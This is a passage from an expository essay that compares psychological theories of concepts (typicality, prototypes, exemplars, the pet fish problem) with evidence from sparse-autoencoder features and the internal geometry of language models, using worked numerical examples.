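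Word frequency could also distort the results. Typical members often have common names, and the vectors of common words may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the category. Uncommon names also tend to split into more tokens. In the overlap test, each extra token can add features to the item's set, which increases the denominator and lowers the score. Shani and colleagues judged that neither words with several meanings nor differences in how models split words could explain their findings, but their checks don't rule out an effect of frequency. I expect frequency to make typical items look closer to the category's name. If so, it casts more doubt on Word2Vec's relatively high scores than on the scores near zero.

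Both studies cover only models whose internals are public. The largest have about 70 billion parameters in one study and 27 billion in the other. Size made little difference within that range, but the range doesn't include the most capable models of 2026.

### Ratings, choices and sentence probabilities

Models agree most closely with people when asked directly for typicality ratings. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, about as well as human participants' ratings did. However, a model's training data may include discussion of Rosch's famous ratings, so success on well-known categories could partly reflect memorization.

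Pedrotti and colleagues avoided that problem by collecting new data in Italian. They asked 365 people to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. They then calculated how readily people named each kind, and treated the most readily named kind of each thing as the most typical. This is a reasonable stand-in for typicality because typical members tend to come to mind easily, but it isn't a rating of how good an example each kind is.

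They then gave eight models pairs of sentences such as "a tumbler is a type of glass" and "a shot glass is a type of glass", and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the sentence with the kind that people named more readily. Chance accuracy was 50%. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 73% on categories for which people had named at most five common kinds, and 61% on those with more than ten. The other seven models scored between 42% and 57% on the second group, close to chance. Llama 3.1 70B also did better when people had named one kind much more readily than the other (70%) than when the two were close (59%).

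These scores are hard to interpret because the probability of a whole sentence depends on the item's name. A sentence about a shot glass could be less probable just because the term "shot glass" is rarer. Misra and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring only the probability of the category's name, since that name stays the same when the item changes.

When models have to name one member of a category, they favour a single answer more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 language models and compared them with American students' answers from around 2004. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, but only 31% of the students' first answers. For fruit, 14% of the students said "orange" first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". The procedures differed, and the paper doesn't present this as a matched experiment. The comparison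 also gives little evidence about typicality ratings, because a model that names an oak every time might still rate a maple almost as highly.

Results from newer models depend on how researchers question them. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied typical events rather than typical members of categories, asking, for example, how likely someone is to mean it when they thank their boss. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, by up to three methods each: comparing probabilities, asking directly, and asking with step-by-step reasoning. They measured agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Only GPT-5.4 scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events (0.43 and 0.51), and only with step-by-step reasoning.

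Category members are probably an easier subject because people write a lot about which birds are common and what birds are like, so GPT-5.4 may not do as badly at rating robins and penguins. There seems to be no published study that repeats Rosch's rating task with models from 2026.

### Why a model's answers and its vectors can disagree

ChatGPT's ratings and the cosine similarities in Shani and colleagues come from different models, so some of the gap between 0.6 and 0.1 may be due to differences in the models' ability. But the two measures could also give different results for a single model.

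A model doesn't have to use cosine similarity to produce an answer, so it could use information about typicality in its vectors that cosine similarity misses. Suppose the first number in each vector represents how typical a bird is, and the other two represent something else. Let "bird" be $(1, 2, 2)$, "robin" be $(2, 0, 2)$ and "penguin" be $(1, 2, 1)$. The cosine similarity with "bird" is about 0.71 for "robin" and 0.95 for "penguin", so the penguin appears more typical. A later layer that used only the first number would put the robin ahead, 2 to 1.

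The model might also work out typicality only when a question calls for it. Processing "This is a robin." doesn't require comparing robins with other birds. When asked how typical a robin is, the model could retrieve the facts that robins are small, sing and fly, and combine them into a rating over several layers. In that case, the vector for "robin" in a neutral sentence would contain the information needed to judge typicality but not the rating itself. Or the model might have learned from text that people call robins typical birds, and repeat this without comparing anything.

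Disagreement in the other direction is also possible. A feature's activation could be closely proportional to human typicality ratings while later layers were affected only by whether the feature was active. The correlation with human ratings would then be real, but it would be little evidence of how the model classifies birds.

### Comparing one feature's strength with human ratings

The obvious experiment is to measure how strongly a category's feature activates for each member and compare the results with human typicality ratings. Nobody seems to have published this for SAE features in a language model. The materials exist, since the human ratings are now machine-readable and Google has released SAEs for the Gemma models that Bolik and colleagues used.

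To test this with birds, researchers could first look for a feature that is active for most birds and inactive for most other things. They would have to choose it without looking at the typicality ratings, because among thousands of features, one is likely to match the ratings by luck. They would also need to check for absorption by more specific features, such as one for penguins, and if it occurs, measure these features together with the general one.

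They would then put the name of each bird into the same set of sentences. The sentences should make clear that the subject is a bird and give each bird the same prominence, so that differences in strength don't come from confidence or amount. The researchers should decide in advance how to combine strengths across tokens and correct for the frequency and length of each name.

Rosch's 1975 list has 54 birds, so a rank correlation above roughly 0.27 would be statistically significant. Her participants agreed with one another far more closely than that, so a significant correlation could still be a poor match to their ratings. Adding McCloskey and Glucksberg's items would also help, because they come with data on both membership and typicality and so could show which of the two activation strength reflects.

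There is some theoretical reason to expect that models reproduce human judgements. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simplified networks in which each category distinction has its own axis. It defines an item's typicality as its position on that axis, so the most typical members are at the extremes. It also shows that averaging the attributes of all the items, weighted by typicality, gives the category's prototype. Because the paper only defines typicality this way, the experiment would still have to test whether the positions of robins and penguins in a trained language model match people's ratings.

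Researchers could also change how strongly a feature is active and test whether this affects the model's typicality ratings. For example, they could ask the model how typical a penguin is as a bird, raise the bird feature to the strength it has for robins, and see whether the rating goes up. They would need to make the same change to unrelated features for comparison, since interfering with a model's internal state can alter its answers for other reasons.

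## Prototypes: whether a feature is a summary of typical members

Even if that experiment showed that robins activate a bird feature more strongly than penguins do, the feature might still not be a prototype, because several different calculations would rank robins above penguins. In prototype theory, the calculation compares each item with a stored summary. To see whether a feature works this way, we need a version of the theory precise enough to compare with the SAE's encoder.

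### A point and a direction

The usual way to make prototype theory precise is to treat each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are attributes, such as size. The prototype $p$ is also a point, normally the average of the category's members. The response to an item $x$ falls as its distance from the prototype grows:

$$s(x) = e^{-c\,\lVert x - p\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert x - p\rVert$ is the straight-line distance, and $c$ sets how quickly the response falls. The response is 1 at the prototype and approaches 0 as an item moves away in any direction.

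If we leave out the constants and ReLU in an SAE's encoder and scale a feature's weights to length 1, the feature's response to an item $x$ is $u \cdot x$, where $u$ is the direction of the weights. This projection measures how far the item lies along that direction. It has no upper limit, so the encoder has no central point.

For example, let the bird direction be $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the bird prototype $(4, 3)$, which lies along that direction. The robin is at the prototype. The third item in the table is an exaggerated bird, with twice the robin's value on each dimension.

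| Item | Vector | Projection | Distance from prototype | Prototype response ($c = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Penguin | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| Exaggerated bird | (8, 6) | 10 | 5 | 0.08 |

Both models rank the robin above the penguin. They differ on the exaggerated bird, which has twice the robin's projection but is the worst example of the three under the prototype model. A study that compared only robins and penguins would miss this difference.

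The projection also doesn't measure differences perpendicular to the direction. An item at $(1, 7)$ has a projection of 5, the same as the robin's, although it is 5 units from the prototype.

Expanding the squared distance shows when the two models agree:

$$\lVert x-p\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2 - 2\,p\cdot x$$

The length of $p$ is the same for every comparison. If all the items also have equal lengths, only $p \cdot x$ varies, so the item with the largest projection is always nearest to the prototype. If we rescale the three items to length 5, the exaggerated bird becomes identical to the robin. The penguin becomes roughly $(4.47, 2.24)$, with a projection of 4.92 and a distance of 0.90. Both models now rank the penguin slightly below the other two.

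Most current language models rescale their internal state to a roughly standard length before each layer processes it. However, the state also contains information about grammar and the rest of the text, so two states of equal length can still differ in how far they extend along the bird direction. A model may also never produce a state like $(8, 6)$, or its later layers may treat such a state the same as a robin's. The unlimited growth is a property of the encoder and is only weak evidence of how the model uses the direction.

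Another version of prototype theory is much closer to a feature. It resembles Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance scores and treats the prototype as a list of weighted attributes. An item belongs to the category if the weights of the attributes it has add up to more than a threshold. A ReLU feature does the same arithmetic. If wings, feathers and flight each have a weight of 1 and the feature's constant is −1.5, the feature is active for anything with at least two of the three. People typically find a two-out-of-three rule hard to discover, as Hampton reports, although they easily learn categories built around a central case.

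If each attribute is either present or absent, an item that has them all gets the highest possible score, and no bird can exceed it by having more of an attribute. The weighted-list and distance versions give different results only when attributes vary in amount, as the numbers in a network's internal state do.

### Averages and ideals

For some categories, people prefer extreme examples to average ones. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou compared ordinary categories with ones that people form to serve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The ideal diet food has no calories, though the average one has some. Barsalou found that a food's closeness to the ideal predicted how good an example people judged it to be, and that its similarity to the average added little to the prediction. For ordinary categories such as birds and fruit, similarity to the average mattered more, though ideals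 also had some influence.

A feature's response resembles closeness to an ideal more than closeness to an average, because the inputs that activate it most strongly lie farthest along its direction. The resemblance is imperfect because a projection has no endpoint, unlike a food's calorie count, which can't fall below zero. Labels based on a feature's strongest activations may therefore describe extreme examples rather than typical ones.

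Barsalou's categories would also make a good test. Ranking diet foods by closeness to an ideal gives a different order from ranking them by closeness to the average, so the activation strengths of a suitable feature could show which order it follows. No one seems to have published such a test.

### The region where a feature is active

If membership means being within some distance of the prototype, the category is a ball. A ReLU feature is instead active in a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that an SAE's design fixes the shape of these regions before training begins. Training can move and tilt a ReLU feature's boundary but can't bend it. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant that sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input, so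 whether a feature is active depends on how strong the other features are, and its region is a union of pyramid-shaped wedges. Using either ReLU design therefore means assuming that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, and using TopK means assuming that concepts differ in angle.

It would be too quick to conclude that ReLU features can't classify by prototypes. Suppose a person stores a prototype $p$ for birds and another, $q$, for fish, and puts each item in the category with the nearer prototype. When we compare the squared distances, the item's own length cancels:

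$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x-q\rVert^2-\lVert x-p\rVert^2\right) = (p-q)\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert p\rVert^2-\lVert q\rVert^2\right)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an encoder's sum, with weights $p - q$ and a constant. A ReLU feature with these values is active for exactly the items nearer to the bird prototype. If the fish prototype is $(3, -2)$, the weights are $(1, 5)$ and the constant is −6. The activation strengths are then 13 for the robin, 1 for the penguin and 32 for the exaggerated bird.

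This feature sorts items just as the two prototypes would, but it is not a summary of birds. Its weights represent how birds differ from fish, so they point about 42 degrees away from the bird prototype. The exaggerated bird is further from the bird prototype than the penguin is, but it activates the feature most strongly because its squared distances to the two prototypes differ the most.

With more than two categories, one boundary may not be enough to separate a concept from everything else. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a single ReLU feature can do so only if the convex hull of the concept's members doesn't touch the convex hull of everything else. A group's convex hull is the smallest region that contains the group and has no dents or holes. If other animals surround birds on all sides,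 no single feature can separate the birds. Several features can enclose them, if an item counts as a bird only when all of those features are active.

Many flat boundaries can also approximate a ball. For a smooth, rounded region in $r$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that some set of $m$ features has an error that shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of features cuts this bound to a quarter in two dimensions, but in 11 dimensions, halving it takes 32 times as many features. These results show that such weights exist, but not that training finds them.

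### An SAE that measures distances

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, called SpaDE, that compares inputs with stored points. Each feature has a learned point $w_i$, which they call a prototype, and the activation strengths are

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\left(-\lambda\, d(x)\right), \qquad d_i(x) = \lVert x - w_i\rVert^2$$

Sparsemax turns the list of negative distances into non-negative numbers that add up to 1, many of them zero. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much of that total goes to nearby points.

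The researchers first tested SpaDE on artificial two-dimensional clusters. They scored each feature's match to a cluster by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active for every member and nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on one that no line could isolate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. The researchers built the second cluster to violate the assumption behind ReLU, so this result mainly confirms the geometric argument.

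The results on DINOv2, an image network, are more informative. SpaDE's best features matched the ten classes of photographs better than the other designs' best features did, and SpaDE's scored 1 for a few classes, including French horns and gas pumps. Hindupur and colleagues also tested small language models trained on an artificial grammar, but no large language models.

SpaDE is still not quite the prototype model, because a feature's strength depends on the other prototypes as well as its own. With the bird and fish prototypes from the earlier example and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penguin gets 0.6 for bird and 0.4 for fish. The robin gets 1 for bird, but so does the exaggerated bird, since the fish prototype is even further away. The strengths always add up to 1, so at least one feature is active even when an input is far from every prototype. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025),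 a summary by the same researchers, describes the region where each feature is active as a union of flat-sided shapes around its prototype, which depend on where the neighbouring prototypes are.

The learned points also need not summarise whole categories. In photographs of springer spaniels, SpaDE found features for the ears, snout and paws. If a distance-based SAE finds cleaner features, this suggests that a network's states form clusters, but not that the network classifies things by measuring distances to the clusters' centres.

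### Convex regions in a conceptual space

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric theory of concepts that includes prototypes but does not equate concepts with them. In his theory, objects are points in a space with meaningful dimensions, such as hue or temperature, and concepts are regions of that space. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses apples as an example. *Red*, *round* and *sweet* are regions in the separate domains of colour, shape and taste. The concept of an apple combines one region from each domain with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the domains correlate.

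Gärdenfors claimed that these regions are convex, which means that anything on a straight line between two members is also a member. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), his reasons included evidence about how people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions. Assigning each item to its nearest prototype also produces convex regions. The points closer to one prototype than to another form a half-space, and each prototype's region is the overlap of the half-spaces from its comparisons with the other prototypes.

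*Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023) describes a version of convexity for graded concepts. For any degree of fit, the items that fit the concept at least that well should form a convex set. The prototype model meets this condition because the items within a given distance of the prototype form a ball. A ReLU feature also meets it because the items that activate it above a given strength form a half-space. We therefore can't use convexity to determine which of the two a network uses.

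*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) reports approximately convex regions in networks for images, audio, text, human activity and medical images. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, generally made the regions more convex. This is partly expected, because a typical classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum for each label and picks the highest, which makes the regions in that layer convex. More interestingly, the convexity of a class before fine-tuning predicted how well the network later learned to classify it.

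*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of concepts in the vision model DINO, describes the prototypes in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces as focal points that are often extreme, so they need not be averages. It proposes that concepts in the network are convex regions built from a few such points, called archetypes. If so, the stored points would be closer to Barsalou's ideals than to averages.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

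*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a single feature may be too small a unit for either comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour, and plotted the model's internal states at layer 19. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a bowl-shaped surface on which hue runs in a circle. When they moved a state smoothly from the centre of the Wednesday states to the centre of the Thursday states, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes. They call the shapes manifolds, but note in a footnote that the term is partly aspirational, since nobody has shown that real representations meet the strict mathematical definition.

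They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer. In principle, a small group of features could cover a whole surface by all being active together, with their strengths giving the position, or each feature could cover its own patch. The SAEs did something in between. Reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added features, and it levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions each surface occupies, so the surfaces were spread over many partly redundant features.

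Many of these features rise and fall along the surface as if each had a preferred point. A half-space can produce this pattern. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a feature points at Wednesday with a constant of −0.5, its strength is 0.5 for Wednesday, about 0.12 for Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 for the other days. Because the day vectors all have the same length, projection and distance rank the days in the same order, so the feature behaves like a prototype of Wednesday.

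The seven days lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, where there is no day, and isn't a prototype of *day of the week*. The years are even less like a set of prototypes. Most of the SAEs learned some features for a year's last digit and others that carry information about the decade. A last-digit feature that responds to 1964, 1974 and 1984 has no typical year.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that features covering the same surface need not point in similar directions. Grouping features by whether they activate together or exclude each other worked better than grouping them by the angles between them. A test of whether a category has a prototype may therefore have to find the right group of features before measuring how strongly they activate.

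In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built the grouping into the method by replacing single directions with blocks of directions. The length of a block's contribution indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the contribution's position within the block indicates which version of the concept is present. For example, one block for rabbit faces in an image network represents the nose and the eyes at different positions. The concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. They also re-examined neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had described as curve detectors, and found that these all read from a single curved surface.

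If a network represented birds this way, robins and penguins could activate a bird block equally strongly at different positions. Typicality might then depend on the distance between positions, and the strength of a single feature would be a poor measure of it. But the surfaces researchers have described so far mostly represent continuous quantities, such as ages and temperatures, or visual properties. There is little evidence on whether everyday categories like birds and furniture have the same structure.

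### The pet fish argument

Even if features do work like prototypes, a well-known objection is that prototypes don't seem to combine. In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. They were criticising a rule from fuzzy set theory, under which an item's score for a combination is the lower of its scores for the parts. If a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, the rule gives it 0.3 as a pet fish. Averaging the two scores would still give only 0.4.

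The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used such cases to argue that concepts can't be prototypes. People can understand endless new combinations of concepts, so the content of a complex concept must follow from its parts and how they combine. But the prototype of *pet fish* doesn't follow from the prototypes of *pet* and *fish*, and some complex concepts, such as *not a cat*, don't seem to have a prototype at all.

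Hampton responded with experiments on how people combine concepts. In 1987 he reported that people build a composite from the attributes of both concepts. Attributes that are important to either concept tend to be important to the combination, and those necessary for either stay necessary. People drop attributes of one concept that conflict with the other, and they add new ones. For instance, pets that are birds live in cages and may talk, though neither attribute is typical of pets or of birds in general.

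These added attributes are the weakest point of the reply, since people seem to get them from knowledge of actual pet birds rather than from the two prototypes. Fodor and Lepore can say this is their complaint. But Hampton also found that people don't combine concepts as strictly as the objection requires. Some people deny that chess is a sport but accept that it is a sport that is also a game. If human concepts don't always combine logically, prototype theory isn't at fault because prototypes don't either.

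The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee replied in 1995 by separating membership from typicality. A guppy is fully a fish, however atypical, and it is fully a pet if someone keeps it as one. Membership in *pet fish* can therefore follow from membership in *pet* and *fish*, even if typicality can't be derived the same way. They also argued that people adjust an adjective's meaning to the noun it modifies. An apple with a few stripes can be a very good striped apple without being a very good example of a striped thing, because people judge its stripes against those of other apples. This reply works for cases like the guppy, but it gives prototypes a smaller role, because something else has to determine membership.

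### Whether features combine

Features might do better, because an SAE reconstructs the model's state by adding them together. Suppose the directions for *pet* and *fish* are at right angles, and a guppy has a strength of 3 on each. A typical pet dog has 5 on *pet* and 0 on *fish*, and a trout has 0 on *pet* and 5 on *fish*. A third feature for *pet fish*, with a direction halfway between the two, would have a strength of about 4.2 for the guppy and 3.5 for the dog and the trout. With a constant of −4 added, this feature would be active only for the guppy, even though the guppy is weaker than the dog on *pet* and weaker than the trout on *fish*. This solves only part of the problem, because adding *pet* and *fish* doesn't supply the fact that pet fish live in tanks.

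Bolik and colleagues tested a simpler kind of combination. They reasoned that if features add up, the phrase "yellow shovel" should activate the features for shovels along with some for yellow. They made 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and then adding as many as five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which features were active at the noun. They then calculated the lost-feature rate, the share of features active for the plain noun that became inactive when they added adjectives.

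The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose by around 20 percentage points over the five steps, more slowly after the second adjective. In comparisons between each phrase and the one just before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. The loss after one adjective was smaller in early layers and approached 50% in deep ones. The pattern was broadly the same in four model families (Gemma, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral) and in Gemma models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

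They had first checked that SAEs can combine features under ideal conditions. In a toy model, they made states by adding together known directions, with 10, 50 or 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space. They trained SAEs on these states and compared the features active for a pair of directions with the features active for either one alone. On measures where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. They got similar results in 1,000 dimensions, except when the SAE had far too few features for the number of directions. The toy states were sums by construction, so the test shows that an SAE can recover a sum when there is one. The losses in real models could mean that the models don't simply add concepts together, or that SAEs fail to recover the sum from more complicated states.

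Neither absorption nor interference, two familiar problems with SAEs, explains all of the loss. Matryoshka SAEs learn broad and narrow features together, which should make absorption, where a specific feature replaces a general one, less common, but they lost features at similar rates. To test for interference, the researchers added random feature directions to the plain noun's state. This caused comparable losses in some layers but didn't reproduce the increase with depth.

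Many of the lost features had also been active earlier in the computation, about 60% of them in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model. At the noun, the encoder's sum for most of these features was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so the adjective seems to have weakened them without pushing the state in the opposite direction. In Mistral 7B, however, the sums were mostly negative.

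The experiment has several limits. TopK SAEs, such as the ones for GPT-2 Small, can't pass the test because they keep a fixed number of features active, so each new one has to displace another. Like the typicality test, the lost-feature rate doesn't account for how strongly each feature was active. Some lost features also have nothing to do with shovels. The first adjective replaces "a" as the word before the noun, so features that respond to a noun directly after an article would disappear at that step. This could be part of the reason the first adjective causes the largest loss.

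Adding an adjective to a noun also makes people less sure of some of its typical attributes. Connolly, Fodor and two colleagues found in 2007 that people are less confident that baby ducks have webbed feet than that ducks do. A person's summary of ducks therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to baby ducks, and some loss of features in a network might be humanlike. To test this, researchers would need to identify which features represent the noun's typical attributes, measure their strengths as words are added, and ask people how likely the same attributes are for each phrase. They could include *pet fish*, which is a much harder case than *yellow shovel*.

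## Exemplars: whether stored instances do the classifying

A network might respond more strongly to robins than to penguins without having any summary of birds, if robins resembled more of the instances of birds it had stored. But it is hard to say what would count as a stored instance, because the trained network may not contain any of the instances it was trained on.

### The context model

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge category membership only from stored instances. A new item retrieves similar instances, and each one counts towards its own category. People may also know general facts about a category, but in this model those facts don't affect the judgement. The stored instances can be incomplete. For example, someone checking whether all the red cards belong together may store little about their shapes.

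To compare two items, the model assigns each dimension a similarity between 0 and 1 and multiplies these values. If two cards have a similarity of 0.5 in colour and 0.2 in shape, their overall similarity is 0.1. One large difference can therefore outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but it isn't alive, and a very low similarity on that dimension brings the product close to zero.

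In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended the model to dimensions that vary continuously, such as size. In his generalized context model, the probability of putting an item $x$ in category $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x, a)}{\sum_{y} s(x, y)}, \qquad s(x, y) = e^{-c \sum_k w_k \lvert x_k - y_k \rvert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the item's similarities to every stored member of $A$, and the denominator is the sum of its similarities to every stored item in any category. The weight $w_k$ is the attention given to dimension $k$, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the model still multiplies similarities across dimensions. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores using summed similarity to explain typicality judgements as well.

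For example, suppose someone has stored three birds with sizes 1, 2 and 9, and that $c$ and the weight are both 1. The summed similarity of a bird of size 2 is $e^{-1} + 1 + e^{-7}$, or about 1.37. For a bird of size 4 it is $e^{-3} + e^{-2} + e^{-5}$, or about 0.19, because no stored bird has a size near 4. A prototype model compares each bird only with the average size, which is 4. It therefore gives the bird of size 4 a response of 1 and the bird of size 2 a response of about 0.14.

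### Human results that separate the models

Many well-known findings fit both prototype and exemplar models. People classify a category's prototype accurately even if they have never seen it, as in Posner and Keele's experiment with dot patterns. An exemplar model predicts this too, because the prototype usually resembles many of the training items. People also forget how to classify the training items faster than they forget how to classify new ones. Psychologists had taken this as a sign that an abstract summary outlasts specific memories, but Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model predicts the same result if forgetting makes stored items harder to tell apart.

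To distinguish between the models, Medin and Schaffer taught 32 people to sort nine cards into two categories. The cards varied in colour, form, size and number, and each dimension had two values, written here as 1 and 0. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. In category A, 1 is the most common value on every dimension, so the prototype is 1111. The card 1110 differs from it on one dimension and 1010 on two, so a prototype model predicts that 1110 will be easier to learn.

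In the context model, close neighbours matter more. The card 1010 differs on a single dimension from two other cards, both in category A. The card 1110 has three such neighbours, two of them in category B. If every mismatch has a similarity of 0.3, the formula gives a probability of 0.85 for classifying 1010 correctly and 0.71 for 1110. As the model predicts, people made fewer errors on 1010, with an average of 3.3 compared with 4.9 on 1110.

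Watermelons vary more in size than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between their usual sizes is more likely to be a watermelon. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) uses this example to explain a weakness of simple prototype models, which store the average size but not how much sizes vary. A person who remembers individual watermelons has information about both the average and the variation.

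Exemplar models have often fitted laboratory data better than prototype models, but the choice of categories may be partly responsible. Zubek and Kuncheva report a criticism made in 2000 by the psychologists David Smith and John Paul Minda, who noted that more than 30 experiments had used Medin and Schaffer's arrangement of five cards in one category and four in the other. The arrangement has few items, several of them ambiguous, and is very hard to learn. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 participants managed to classify all nine items without an error within 32 attempts. Participants may memorise the cards because nothing else works, and their results would then tell us little about how people recognise everyday categories such as birds.

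In 2020 Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths tested prototype and exemplar models on natural images. They collected more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs from ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and used image networks to turn each photograph into a vector. They then tested how well each model predicted the human judgements from these vectors. Simple prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, which had usually done better in laboratory experiments. The study compared accounts of how people classify and used the networks only to represent the photographs, so it is not direct evidence about how the networks classify. But it does show that an exemplar model's advantage can disappear when the categories and the way items are represented change.

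### Training examples in a network's weights

A simple classifier shows how training examples might survive in a network's weights. Suppose it multiplies an input $x$ by a vector of weights $w$, and that training starts with all the weights at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. In this classifier, every step adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. After training, $w = \sum_i a_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $a_i$ is the total multiple of it that training added. The response to a new input is then

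$$w \cdot x = \sum_i a_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

On the left, the classifier compares the input with a single stored vector, while on the right it compares the input with every training example and adds up the results. The two calculations always give the same number. For instance, if the training birds are $(4, 3)$ and $(2, 1)$, each with a multiple of one half, then $w$ is their average, $(3, 2)$. A new item at $(1, 1)$ has products of 7 and 3 with the two birds, which average to 5, and its product with $(3, 2)$ is also 5.

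An SAE feature closely resembles this case. Under plain gradient descent, its encoder weights equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of the internal states in its training data, each with the constant $b_d$ subtracted. We can describe the feature's value before the ReLU equally well as a comparison of the input with one direction or as a weighted comparison with many training states.

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that something similar holds for deep networks. He claimed that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, which is a method that stores training examples and responds to a new input according to its similarity to them. If the training steps are extremely small, the network's output $y(x)$ after training is

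$$y(x) = y_0(x) + \sum_i \int a_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt, \qquad K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)$$

Here $y_0(x)$ is the output before training, and $a_i(t)$ measures how strongly the error on example $i$ pushes that example's output up or down at time $t$. The gradient $\nabla_w y(x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would change with a small change to each weight. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same weight changes affect both outputs. Each training example therefore changes the outputs for inputs that the network currently treats as similar to it, and the final output is the initial output plus all these changes.

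This is weaker support for exemplar theory than it seems. The equation describes how the network reached its output, but the trained network doesn't carry out the sum, and evaluating it would require the training data and a record of how the weights changed. The measure of similarity also changes during training and depends on everything the network has learned. The result applies to any network trained this way, including one that has learned a strict rule for odd numbers, so we can't use it to determine which networks classify by stored instances.

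Influence functions estimate how a trained model's output would change if one training example had counted for more or less. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was usually spread over many training passages, and that in larger models the most influential passages were related to the output more abstractly. The results would have looked more like retrieval of particular memories if a few similar passages had accounted for most of each output.

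However, a prototype also depends on the instances that produced it. If three birds have sizes 1, 2 and 9, removing the largest lowers the average from 4 to 1.5. A large influence therefore shows that an example mattered during training, but not that the model stored it separately.

One part of a language model does look like a memory. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers, which process each token's state separately, as key-value memories:

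$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The layer compares the state $x$ with each key $k_i$, and the function $f$ turns the result into a weight for the corresponding value $v_i$. If the keys were individual training instances and the values were their categories, this would be close to an exemplar model. But Geva and colleagues found that the keys responded to patterns that many texts share, such as a particular last word in early layers or television shows in late ones. Their model had about 65,000 keys and its training text had over 100 million tokens, so it couldn't have a separate key for each instance. The memory seems to consist mostly of patterns, as one would expect if it stored many small summaries.

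Language models can also reproduce some training passages word for word, so they store some instances in a recoverable form. This does not show whether they use those instances to classify other inputs.

### Instances in the prompt

A prompt can contain labelled examples, such as a list of animals with "bird" or "fish" after each one. In this case, the model has the instances available while it classifies. For each earlier token, it keeps separate vectors that later tokens can consult through a mechanism called attention. The output of attention is

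$$\sum_i \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}\, v_i$$

where $q$, the query, comes from the current token, and the keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ come from earlier tokens. (Models also divide each product by a constant, which we can leave out.) If each value is 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else, the output is the share of the total similarity that belongs to birds. This has the same form as the generalized context model.

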